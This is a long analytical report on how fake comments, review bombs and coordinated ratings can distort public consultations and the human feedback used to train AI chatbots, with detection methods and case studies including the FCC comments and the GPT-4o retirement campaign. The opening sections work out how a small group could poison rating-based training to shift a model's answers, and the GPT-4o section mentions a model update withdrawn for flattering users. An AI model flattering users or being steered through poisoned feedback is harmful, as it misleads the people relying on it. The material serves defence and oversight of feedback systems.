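An operator can repeat the MIT experiment on a copy of its own system. It adds 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800 artificial hostile ratings to a normal month of feedback, leaves its usual filters on, and trains one copy of the model on each mixture. It then compares these copies' open-ended answers with those of a copy trained only on the normal feedback. Repeating the runs with twice as much ordinary feedback shows whether the number of hostile ratings or their share of all feedback matters more. The operator should test both a subject that users rarely rate and one they rate often, and keep adding ratings until the attack works, because the effect may appear suddenly.

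The result is a number of ratings, which still has to be converted into people:

people needed = hostile ratings needed in training / (ratings per person × share of ratings that reach training)

Suppose an assistant's answers about an obscure subject change if 200 hostile ratings reach training. Each person can rate once a week, the operator trains on four weeks of feedback, and half of all ratings pass filtering. The attack then takes 200 / (4 × 0.5) = 100 people. If the operator lets people rate as often as they like, one person is enough.

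Lowering the assistant's approval rate takes far more people. If *R* people normally respond and a group adds only thumbs-down, the group needs *R* × (old approval / new approval − 1) members. With 100,000 weekly raters, lowering approval from 70% to 65% requires about 7,700 people, who have to come back every week. An operator who watches only the approval rate would not notice the hundred people working on the obscure subject. Even if they all pressed thumbs-down in the same week, approval would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points.

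## Detecting fabricated comments and signatures

A hundred people could change the imaginary assistant's answers on an obscure subject, and so could one person posing as a hundred. Comment forms and complaint lines are easy to abuse this way because anyone can give any name.

Most of the evidence on fabricated participation comes from petitions and from US public consultations, in which agencies invite comments on proposed rules. The cases below concern internet access and gas heaters rather than chatbots, but the submissions take much the same form, with a text, a name and usually an address.

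### Form letters, borrowed names and invented people

Suppose an AI company receives 500 identical messages objecting to its rule on political satire. The text would be the same whether the signatures were genuine or fabricated. An advocacy group may have written the message and asked its members to send it, in which case the senders are real people who agree with it. But someone may instead have taken 500 names from an old customer list and sent the messages without asking, or used software to invent the names.

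| | Does the person exist? | Did they agree to the comment? | Likely result of contacting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form letter | Yes | Yes | They confirm it |
| Borrowed name | Yes | No | They deny it |
| Invented person | No | No | The message bounces or nobody replies |

One batch can contain all three. A firm that has promised its client a fixed number of comments may recruit some real supporters and make up the rest. There are also unclear cases, such as someone who ticked a box to enter a prize draw and never read the letter. It therefore makes more sense to estimate how much of a batch is false than to call the whole batch real or fake. (How much weight 500 genuine form letters deserve is a separate question.)

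### 22 million comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC received a record of more than 22 million comments. Four years later, New York's attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General*.

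Fake comments supported both sides. Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated over 8.5 million comments for repeal, or about 50 cents per comment. Another 9.3 million fake comments supported the existing rules. A 19-year-old student in California submitted 7.7 million of those, using software and invented identities, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The attorney general could not trace the other 1.6 million, many of which gave postal addresses outside the United States. Removing the fakes left about a fifth of the comments.

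The campaign for repeal hired lead generators, companies that collect and sell consumers' contact details, to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws. Nearly all of these companies made up the responses instead, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021). BuzzFeed News's *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* traces one chain of contractors. Broadband for America engaged a political consultancy, which brought in a second company, which turned to a small advertising firm in California. The firm claimed that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment. In fact, it had copied about 1.4 million of the names from a stolen database posted online, and most of the rest from a list it had supplied for another FCC proceeding a year earlier.

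The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud, although the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million. A client may know only that it ordered and received comments, so tracing a batch to the company that uploaded it won't necessarily reveal who paid for it or what they knew.

Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, raised concerns about fake comments in May 2017, and people who found their own names on comments they disagreed with asked the FCC's chairman to investigate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). The New York attorney general's office then asked the FCC for its logs and other records at least nine times in six months and got no response, according to Free Press' *Fake Comments, FCC Obstruction and the 'Dirty Trickster'*. The FCC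 repealed the net neutrality rules that December. The operator of an AI feedback system holds its own logs, so it can start checking as soon as the first person complains.

### 20,000 emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. More than 20,000 emails had opposed the rules, while most items on the board's agenda get fewer than ten comments.

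A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, and he did not answer the newspaper's question about who had paid for the campaign.

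The agency contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. Five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it, as Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

The three denials are good evidence that some of the emails were false, but very weak evidence of how many. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample of all the senders, the 95% confidence interval for the share of false emails would run from 15% to 95%, or from about 3,000 emails to 19,000. They were not a random sample, because 167 of the 172 people contacted did not reply. People whose names were misused may be angry enough to answer, which would make the share look too high, while invented people can't answer at all, which would make it look too low. The agency was right to say that it could not draw a definitive conclusion from its data.

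CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied using AI in this campaign, although the company offers clients AI tools that personalise messages. He had earlier told a trade magazine that CiviClick reached out to more than half a million people in the region. If that figure is right, about 4% of them would have had to agree to send a message. A dated record of each person's agreement would be much better evidence than the denial or the five replies. It would still need checking, because the advertising firm in the FCC case had fabricated such records.

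Some supporters of a crackdown have claimed more than this evidence shows. *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a letter in which associations of cities and counties wrote that a consultant had used AI to generate the emails and that "many" people had disowned them. The agency never established that AI wrote the emails, and three people disowned them.

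The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But according to Klink, almost 40 local governments and 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge in court any penalties on gas appliances.

A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the Bay Area Council, a business group, campaigned against a rule to phase out gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters on the group's behalf. The *San Francisco Chronicle* found at least ten people who said they had never agreed to the comments in their names. The company may have sent some of the 85 letters at the signers' request. The oil company Chevron gave the Council about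 $150,000 during the quarter in which the Council campaigned, but neither would say what the money was for. The air district's staff had recommended delaying the rule by a year, but it survived, according to *A Breath of Fresh Air. Bay Area Residents Win Again* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had campaigned for the rule.

### California's new law

Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. No formal investigation of the Los Angeles case had begun by March 2026, when Takemura wrote about it. The legislature passed SB 1159 with no votes against, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026.

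*SB 1159* (GovBuddy, 2026) makes it illegal to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. People may still use AI to help with their own comments, as long as they do not send far more than an ordinary person would.

This ban probably wouldn't have covered the largest known frauds, because copying names from a stolen database doesn't require AI. If Clevinger's denial is true, it also wouldn't cover the Los Angeles emails, even if every name on them was used without consent. Other laws against impersonation may apply in both cases. An operator writing its own terms of use could avoid this gap by banning comments in another person's name without their consent, whatever tool the sender used.

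The law also lets agencies use certain tools to check for AI. The Assembly committee describes these tools as checking audio, images and video, so they would not work on an email. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected that officials have no clear way to tell which comments come from people and might have to question members of the public to find out.

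### A counter that anyone could raise

Someone may be able to inflate a comment count without using false names. More than 200 US agencies publish proposed rules and collect comments on Regulations.gov. Until September 2026, the site's form asked anyone who attached a file whether it contained comments from more than one person. Those who said yes could enter any number up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public total.

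In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing the loophole on the docket, or public file, of one proposal. The count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had already cited 500,000 comments on a proposal to change the rules for federal grants. The website showed 496,606 comments received on that proposal but only 164,654 posted. On 4 September GSA, which runs the website, removed the question from the form. Six days later it gave the count a clearer label, but it did not correct the old totals.

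To see whether anyone else had used the loophole, Marcum and Haddad compared the number of comments received with the number posted for 300 randomly chosen proposals. Most matched closely, but a maintenance order for one Airbus model showed 656,575 comments received and four posted. They could not prove that someone had inflated the first number but could think of no other explanation.

A large gap between the number of comments received and the number posted can also have a legitimate explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency often posts one copy of a form letter to represent thousands. It listed 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted for its proposal on which waters federal law protects, and 47 of the posted records each represented a mass campaign.

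The safest approach for an operator is to count only the submissions it has received. If an association writes on behalf of 5,000 members, the operator can count the letter as one submission and note the claimed membership beside it.

A high comment count is not suspicious in itself. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, examined 19.77 million published comments in 62,432 dockets. The average is 317 per docket, but hardly any docket gets close to that number, because a few very large ones hold many of the comments. The distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. In a simple example, one docket in ten gets more than 100 comments, one in a hundred more than 1,000 and one in a thousand more than 10,000. The real distribution follows this pattern only roughly.

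Extremely high comment counts have also become more common. Published comments rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025, and the increase did not come from agencies opening more dockets. An alarm set to go off whenever a topic drew a hundred times the average number of comments would flag the topics people care about most.

### Signatures on petitions

A petition signature usually comes with no text, so checks for fabrication depend on who signed, from where and when. In June 2016, after the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union, a petition on Parliament's website for a second referendum gained more than 4 million signatures. The House of Commons Petitions Committee removed about 77,000 as fraudulent, under 2% of the final total. Tens of thousands of signatures supposedly came from Vatican City, which has fewer than 1,000 residents.

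The number of signatures removed is a minimum count of the fakes, because a fraudulent signer who entered a British postcode instead of Vatican City would have been much harder to find. But nothing suggests that most of the 4 million signatures were fraudulent, and the petition was still very popular after the obvious fakes were removed.

*Rapid Rise and Decay in Petition Signing* (Yasseri, Hale and Margetts, 2017) found that genuine support also concentrates on a few petitions. Of about 20,000 petitions to the British government, over 99% never reached 10,000 signatures, and about 0.1% reached 100,000. Growth came mostly in the first day or two and then faded quickly. A sudden rush of signatures is normal for a successful petition, so an operator needs other evidence before treating it as fraud.

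### Finding copied text

Comments contain more to compare. Software can find copies even when the senders have changed some of the words. One common method splits each comment into overlapping runs of three words and calculates

similarity = runs found in both comments / runs found in either comment

Two complaints about a chatbot might read "The new version refuses simple questions about my medicine" and "The new version refuses simple questions about our taxes". Each contains seven three-word runs, starting with "the new version" and "new version refuses". They share five of the nine distinct runs, so their similarity is 5/9, or 0.56. Comments written independently by two people would usually score close to zero. The operator chooses a threshold and groups comments whose similarity exceeds it. An ordinary computer can compare all of the about 200 million pairs among 20,000 comments.

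A high score means the comments probably have a common source, but it doesn't distinguish a form letter from a fabrication, because both start from a template. Other traces of a template have the same limit. One email in the Los Angeles case thanked the air district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. That looks like a mailing error, which a campaign with real supporters could also make.

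AI-written text defeats this method. A language model can turn the complaint about medicine into "Since the update it will not even answer basic health queries", which shares no run of words with the original, and can do the same thousands of times. Farrell and Schneier warned of this in 2021 in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, writing that investigators had detected the FCC fraud because it was relatively crude. Software that compares meaning instead of words would still group the two complaints, but it would also group them with complaints from everyone who had noticed the same fault independently, which are the comments an operator most needs to keep.

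Detecting AI-written text is not a good replacement. Detectors make mistakes, and even a perfect one would flag complaints from the many real people who ask a chatbot to help them write. Such a complaint is not fraudulent if the sender read it and agreed with it. The detector would also miss fraud that involves no AI, such as a handwritten letter that uses someone's name without permission.

### Checking times and addresses

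Upload logs can help an operator detect fabricated comments even when the text of each one has been reworded. The FCC's logs recorded each uploader's internet address and the time to the millisecond, according to Gizmodo. With such logs, an operator can see whether 5,000 comments with different names came from one computer, or arrived exactly two seconds apart through the night.

Comments that share a source may still be genuine. The FCC accepted spreadsheets full of comments and let advocacy groups build their own forms that fed directly into its system, so thousands of real people's comments could arrive from one source. CiviClick sent several messages under different names from the same email address, which an honest mailing service might also do. Finding a shared source is useful because it identifies the uploader, whom the operator can ask for proof that the people named agreed to the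 comments.

A careful fabricator can also rent many internet addresses and send the comments slowly. Sending them slowly is easier on a permanent channel than in a consultation, because the channel has no deadline.

Address checks test whether a postal address exists, whether it lies in the right area and whether the same email address appears under several names. They are good at catching carelessly invented people, such as the thousands of supposed signatories in Vatican City. They rarely catch real people's names used without permission, because the details are genuine. Experts in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* suggest asking for a postcode. This is little trouble for honest commenters, but someone using a stolen database may well have the postcode too.

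Comparing a whole batch of comments with older submissions and known leaks can help detect borrowed names. The advertising firm in the FCC case had reused about 100,000 names from an earlier proceeding. Finding one person's details in a leaked database is little evidence of fabrication, since many people's details have leaked. But if more than nine in ten names in a batch come from the same leak, as they did in that case, it is very unlikely that those people all decided to comment.

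### Asking the people named

The most direct check is to ask the people named on comments whether they sent them. Officials sometimes do this by accident. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails that CiviClick had helped produce in support of a gas pipeline, and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about the emails.

A deliberate check of whether people submitted the comments under their names works best with a random sample from each group of similar comments and another from the remaining comments. The second sample shows how often people deny or forget submitting comments that nobody has reason to doubt. For example, if an AI company receives 6,000 comments on a draft rule and 5,000 of them resemble each other, it could contact 300 people from that group and 300 from the other 1,000.

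| | Similar comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 36 | 88 |
| Denied | 24 | 2 |
| No reply | 150 | 204 |
| Message undeliverable | 90 | 6 |
| Total contacted | 300 | 300 |

Among those who replied, 40% denied sending the similar comments, compared with 2% for the other comments. Messages to 30% of the people listed on the similar comments were undeliverable, compared with 2% in the comparison group. Mistyped addresses may explain some of these, but the difference is so large that many of the commenters are probably invented. The company can't give an exact share of false comments because half the first sample did not reply, but it knows that the problem is large and mostly limited to one group.

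The number of replies matters more than the number of people contacted. If 10% of comments are false, an operator needs 29 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one denial. Estimating the share of false comments to within about 10 percentage points takes up to 96 replies. At the Los Angeles agency's response rate, that would mean contacting about 3,300 people, so reminders and phone calls would help more than a longer mailing list. As with any survey, the results can still mislead if people who reply differ from those who don't.

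When the operator asks people whether they submitted a comment, the question should be neutrally worded and include the comment itself. Someone who tapped a button in a text message may not think they "wrote a letter", so the operator should also ask whether they allowed anyone to send the comment for them. People are less likely to have forgotten if they are asked within days rather than months.

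This check still works when comments are AI-written, but it can fail when the contact details are false. A fabricator who supplied an email address they control will receive the question and can use a language model to write a convincing confirmation. The operator should therefore contact at least part of the sample through details that did not come with the comment, such as a phone number from a public directory or the email address on an existing customer account.

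## Handling coordinated reviews and ratings

Review bombing is a form of brigading in which a crowd gives a product very low ratings within a few days, often for reasons other than its quality. Asking people whether they really sent a comment doesn't help against it, because most of them will say yes. Review sites were dealing with review bombs, and with sellers who buy fake positive reviews, long before chatbots had rating buttons.

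### Sincere anger from real accounts

Sony released the video game *The Last of Us Part II* on 19 June 2020. Trailers had already revealed parts of the story, so people who objected to its two female leads and same-sex romance had time to organise. On Metacritic, a site that publishes scores from critics and the public, the game's user score dropped below 5 out of 10 within days. It later settled at 5.7, compared with a typical score of about 7.

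Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo (2021), in *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, collected 65,466 reviews of the game and searched the 51,120 English ones for signs of fabrication, such as copied text and near-identical usernames. They found 1,722 suspicious reviews, or 3.4% of the English total. The true number of fakes may be higher, because well-written ones would pass this test and Metacritic may already have deleted others.

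Some 79% of the English-language reviewers had reviewed nothing else on Metacritic. They gave the game 5.15 on average, compared with 4.63 from more experienced reviewers, so excluding them as suspected fake accounts would have lowered the game's average. Many had apparently joined to defend it. A wave of 10s followed four to six days of very low scores, and some of the reviewers who gave a 10 admitted that the game didn't deserve it but wanted to offset scores they considered unfair.

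Paid fake reviews are usually positive and meant to go unnoticed. In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), He, Hollenbeck and colleagues observed about 23 Facebook groups a day in which Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. A reviewer buys the product with a real account and gives it five stars in return for a refund and sometimes a commission.

Review bombs are harder to tell apart from reviews by many unhappy customers. Coronado-Blázquez (2024), in *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings*, selected 68 games that critics had scored at least 4 points higher than users. These games had an average of 777 user reviews each, compared with 80 for other games. Coronado-Blázquez counted scores of 1 or less as review bombing and trained software to recognise those reviews from their text, with 88% accuracy.

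That definition does not require coordination, however. The most typical words included "money", "refund", "promise" and the names of game companies, but no political terms. Someone who paid full price for a bad remake of an old favourite would write much the same review without any campaign.

### How review sites respond

Valve, which runs the Steam games store, introduced its remedy in March 2019. Software monitors every game for unusual review activity and alerts a team, which investigates the cause. If the team decides that the reviews are off topic, it marks the period and excludes all reviews posted then from the score, according to the company statement in Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores*. The reviews stay on the page, and users can change a setting to include them in the score, as GamesIndustry.biz's *Steam removes "off-topic review bombs" from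 overall game review scores* explains.

Valve asks whether the subject of the reviews affects how happy future buyers will be with the game. Kotaku reported that Valve decided, after long debates, that complaints about copy protection and licence agreements fail this test because the "general" player cares less about them. Yet Steamworks' *User Reviews*, Valve's current guide for developers, calls a company's business practices a valid subject for a review, and a single off-topic review still counts towards the score. So the same complaint may count when one person makes it but not when thousands make it in the same week.

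The remedy also discards reviews that were not part of the coordinated campaign. Valve acknowledged that no review posted in a marked period counts, which presumably includes praise, as GamingOnLinux (2019) noted. This matters little for a game with years of reviews, but a new game could lose most of its reviews.

Rotten Tomatoes, a film review site, says that since May 2019 it has marked an audience rating as verified if the person bought a ticket through the ticket seller Fandango. Where such checks are possible, the default audience score uses only verified ratings. Hostile raters must therefore buy a ticket to affect that score, but it also leaves out people who bought theirs elsewhere. The check would not stop paid reviewers like those on Amazon, who do buy the product.

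Some sites delay ratings. After people attacked *Captain Marvel*, Rotten Tomatoes stopped accepting audience ratings before a film opens, according to CinemaBlend's *Rotten Tomatoes Rolls Out New Policy For Audience Score To Fight Trolling*. Metacritic has used a 48-hour wait after a game's release, which prevents people from scoring a long game before they could have finished it. But only about a fifth of the English reviews of *The Last of Us Part II* arrived in the first two days, and people who had organised before the release could easily have waited.

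Cantone and colleagues instead propose letting people rate a product before its release and again afterwards. A sudden rush of new accounts is normal after a big release but suspicious before one. They have not tested the idea.

Yelp may stop all reviews on a business's page when the business attracts sudden public attention. It also displays an alert that reviews must describe first-hand experience. In 2025 it placed about 1,450 of these alerts on American pages and removed more than 80,000 reviews, up from 920 alerts and more than 56,900 removals in 2024. Google's *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* describes a similar pause on Google Maps when spam reviews suddenly spike. A pause also temporarily prevents genuine customers from posting reviews.

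There is little public evidence on how well these measures work. Yelp's figures measure its own activity, and they could rise because there were more incidents or because Yelp detected more of them. They do not show how many of the removed reviews came from real customers. Valve tells developers that surges calm down after a few days and that it has seen no correlation between review bombs and purchases, but it gives no data.

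The evidence on paid reviews is discouraging, though several years old. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) describes an infiltration of a service that arranged Amazon reviews and a study of 16,000 products that used such services. Amazon had delisted 0.1% of the products, and new reviews quickly replaced any it removed.

### The US rule against fake reviews

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned several of these practices in its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which took effect that October. Businesses may not write, buy or sell fake reviews, pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, or suppress negative ones. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*.

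The rule does not cover most review bombing. Under FTC staff guidance, ordinary consumers aren't liable for the reviews they write, and misstating an opinion, rather than an experience, is not a violation. A site that only hosts reviews is exempt and has no duty to investigate them. The guidance defines a consumer review as one published on a site that displays such reviews, so the rule probably doesn't cover a private thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer.

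The FTC began public enforcement with warning letters in December 2025. In spring 2026 it announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement sold to make children taller. According to National Law Review, the FTC alleged that they rewarded customers for five-star reviews and had employees post fake ones. In May, the federal government and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, accusing it of inventing local repair companies and posting five-star reviews to dilute real one-star reviews, the FTC said.

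In November 2026 the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million and accepted a ban on suppressing negative reviews, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*. The case also concerned late deliveries, customer service and the origin of cotton, so the payment does not relate to reviews alone. Shein did not admit liability.

### Detecting a sudden burst

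A burst detector compares today's count with the usual one. Suppose a chatbot's answers about one medicine usually get 20 thumbs-down a day. If people rate independently, the standard deviation of the daily count is √20, or about 4.5. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at 34 or more thumbs-down, which would happen by chance about one day a year.

Real counts vary more than this because of weekends and news, so the operator should measure the spread in its own records. The median of recent weeks is also a better choice for the normal level, because one earlier burst hardly changes it.

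When the alarm goes off, the operator first looks at the number of conversations and thumbs-up ratings. If these have risen as much as the thumbs-down ratings, more people are asking about the medicine. If only the thumbs-down ratings have risen, someone has to check whether the cause is a new version, a wrong dosage or a post urging people to click. Valve leaves this step to people for good reason. When it ran its software over Steam's entire history, it found many causes of unusual activity, and off-topic review bombs seemed to be only a few of them.

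The operator also has to count ratings separately for each subject, because a hundred people hardly affect the total. If each of them gives the medicine one thumbs-down a week, that adds 14 a day, which raises the medicine's daily count to about 34 and sets off the alarm on roughly half the days. But an operator who watches 5,000 subjects of this size will get about 13 false alarms a day.

A campaign can still avoid detection by adding a few members each week, so that the level of activity treated as normal rises with it. Paid reviewers on Amazon already spread out their reviews and write some negative ones to look genuine.

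### Finding accounts that act together

A slow campaign can still leave a pattern in who rated what. He et al. identified about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers had tried to buy reviews in the Facebook groups, and chose 2,714 competing products for comparison. They then linked any two products that shared a reviewer. Sellers who buy reviews draw on a much smaller pool of reviewers than the millions of customers who might review an ordinary product, so their products share more reviewers.

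Next, the researchers measured how closely each product's neighbours were linked to each other. If a product shares reviewers with four others, those four form six pairs. If five of those pairs also share reviewers, the product's clustering coefficient is 5/6, or 0.83. The researchers also measured eigenvector centrality, which is high for products linked to other well-connected products. They then trained software on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest.

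| Information used | Review buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 80% | 16% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 75% | 14% |
| Words in the reviews | 56% | 7% |
| Everything, including images | 83% | 12% |

Shared reviewers were only slightly more informative than ratings and timing, but they are harder to disguise. A seller can ask for different wording or a later date, but can't easily find reviewers who have never worked for anyone else. Some of the competitors counted as wrongly flagged may also have bought reviews without the researchers noticing, in which case the software was more accurate than measured.

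A chatbot operator can't copy this method directly, because users rate answers in their own private conversations. The operator can instead link accounts that rate the same subjects in the same direction. Suppose 100,000 accounts each rate five of 5,000 equally popular subjects. Any two particular accounts have about a 1 in 200 million chance of sharing three subjects. But 100,000 accounts form 5 billion pairs, so about 24 pairs will share three subjects by coincidence.

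If only two accounts rate the same three subjects, the match is weak evidence of coordination. Forty accounts that do so almost certainly have something in common, but it could be their job, for example if they are all nurses who use the chatbot at work.

### When most flagged accounts are innocent

If 1,000 of 100,000 accounts are coordinated, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 900 coordinated accounts and 1,980 honest ones. Only 31% of those 2,880 flagged accounts are coordinated, because honest accounts outnumber coordinated ones 99 to 1 overall.

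The error rates in the two review studies would give worse results for the same mix. Neither study's software was built to judge accounts, so the table only illustrates how much the error rates affect the results.

| Error rates from | Coordinated accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| Metacritic text (catches 73%, wrongly flags 4%) | 730 | 3,960 | 16% |
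| Amazon network (catches 80%, wrongly flags 16%) | 800 | 15,840 | 5% |

More than a third of the products in He and colleagues' data had bought reviews, so about 73% of flagged products would in fact have bought them. An operator who reads about an accurate detector should therefore check how common coordinated accounts were in the test.

Deleting every flagged account can distort the approval rate more than the campaign does. If 70% of the 99,000 honest accounts press thumbs-up and all 1,000 coordinated accounts press thumbs-down, approval falls from 70% to 69.3%. Deleting the flagged accounts brings it back to 69.9% if the detector's mistakes fall evenly on satisfied and dissatisfied users. But if the detector looks for unusual numbers of thumbs-down, most of the honest accounts it flags will belong to dissatisfied users. If all 1,980 do, approval rises to 71.4%, an error about twice as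 large as the one the campaign caused.

Requiring a second sign of coordination makes flags more reliable. If another detector has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, both will flag 810 coordinated accounts and only about 40 honest ones, so 95% of the accounts flagged twice are coordinated. In practice the mistakes will often overlap. For example, colleagues in one office may share both an internet address and an interest in the same subjects. A person should therefore review a sample of the flagged accounts before the operator discards any ratings, and the operator should check whether approval among the honest accounts in that sample is unusually low.

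### Undoing the damage to a model

Valve can leave a week of reviews out of a score, and put them back if it made a mistake, because the score is calculated from stored reviews. A developer can't subtract ratings from a trained model in the same way, because their effect on the model's parameters is mixed with the effects of the other training data. The developer has to restore an earlier version or train again without the suspicious ratings.

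Restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is faster than retraining but also undoes any improvements in the same update. Retraining can keep those improvements, but a developer that used the ratings to train a reward model has to retrain that too. Some of the newer ratings may also be unsuitable, because users were rating answers from the affected version.

It is therefore much better to check ratings before training on them. The operator can hold each rating back for two weeks, which gives most of the benefit of Metacritic's delay while still letting people rate whenever they like. The operator also needs a record of which ratings went into each version, so that it can retrain without the bad ones.

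Excluding all ratings from a period, as Steam does, is riskier for a chatbot than for a game. If the developer released a new version during that period, the discarded ratings may be the only early feedback on it. Excluding only the ratings on one subject would lose much less feedback.

Verifying that raters have used the chatbot adds little to thumbs ratings, because the buttons appear only under its answers. The hostile user in Hillel and colleagues' experiments would have passed this check. Verification is more useful for a public comment form, where someone can complain about a model they have never tried.

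A review bomb is partly a public protest whose participants can watch the score fall, whereas most chatbot ratings are hidden from other users. This makes chatbot ratings less attractive for protest but no less useful to someone who wants to change the model quietly. Steam's users can see which periods Valve marked, read the reviews and turn off the exclusion. A chatbot's users can't choose a model trained on the excluded ratings, but the operator can at least publish which subjects and dates it left out, and why.

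## Deciding how much say an organised group should have

Even after an operator removes paid reviews and feedback from invented people, much of what remains may come from people who agreed to act together. Unions, charities and residents' associations regularly do this, and it is often the only way for individuals to get a company's attention. Capture requires lasting control of the results, so winning once with a good argument does not count as capture.

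### Questions to ask about a campaign

The operator first has to know whether the group's supposed members exist and agreed to take part. Comments submitted in people's names without their consent deserve no weight as opinions, although an argument in a fabricated comment may still be correct.

The operator should next consider who organised the campaign and who paid for it. Most readers would judge a letter against electric heaters differently if they knew that a gas company had financed it, although funding does not make a campaign illegitimate. An operator can ask the organiser of any mass submission to name its main funders. If the organiser refuses, the signers may not know who paid either, so the operator should be cautious about the campaign without assuming that they are insincere.

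People affected by a decision usually know things that others don't, and they have more to lose. But they often outnumber the people who write in. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, it also affects the user's family, and the user may be the person least likely to want the chatbot changed.

It also matters whether people speak for themselves. When an association writes on behalf of 5,000 members, the operator can ask whether it polled them or its director wrote the letter alone.

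How much the answers matter depends on whether the channel is meant to count how many people hold each view or to gather their arguments. A campaign distorts a count by bringing in only one side. If the aim is to gather arguments, 5,000 identical letters still contribute one, and it may be excellent.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The best-documented campaign about an AI model concerns GPT-4o, whose April 2025 update OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that OpenAI gave no notice period. Users protested on Reddit and on X, where they used the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave way the next day.

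| Date | What users objected to or asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Removal without notice | Restored the model for paying users within days and promised "plenty of notice" of any future removal |
| September 2025 | ChatGPT moved sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to other models | Explained that this was a safety measure and kept it |
| October 2025 | Assurances that GPT-4o would stay | Altman promised paying adults continued access, at least for the time being |
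| January–February 2026 | Cancellation of the planned retirement | Removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days after the announcement |
| July 2026 | Publication of the model's weights (its trained parameters), or at least a promise not to delete them | Had not responded by October |

*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a campaign to save GPT-4o whose demands shrank over time. The largest petition had 23,930 signatures by October 2026, but a separate one for the model's weights had only 472. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco office after the company retired the model. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but that access ends on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

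OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons for the retirement. It had built what users liked about GPT-4o into newer models, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Campaigners disputed the second reason because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o and ChatGPT often switched paying users to GPT-5. Their objection has some force, because if 5% of all users had a subscription that included GPT-4o, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima, points out that even the official figure could mean hundreds of thousands of people a day. It also reports that OpenAI officials found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, a reason for the retirement that the announcement didn't give.

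### Who took part

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts under the hashtag in the first nine days. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts, while more than half of the accounts posted only once. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work and similar tasks.

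Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to appeal to users' rights (28% compared with 15%). They were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Lai concludes that taking away the choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. The posts fit that explanation but can't establish it, because people who already think in terms of rights may also be quicker to describe a change as forced.

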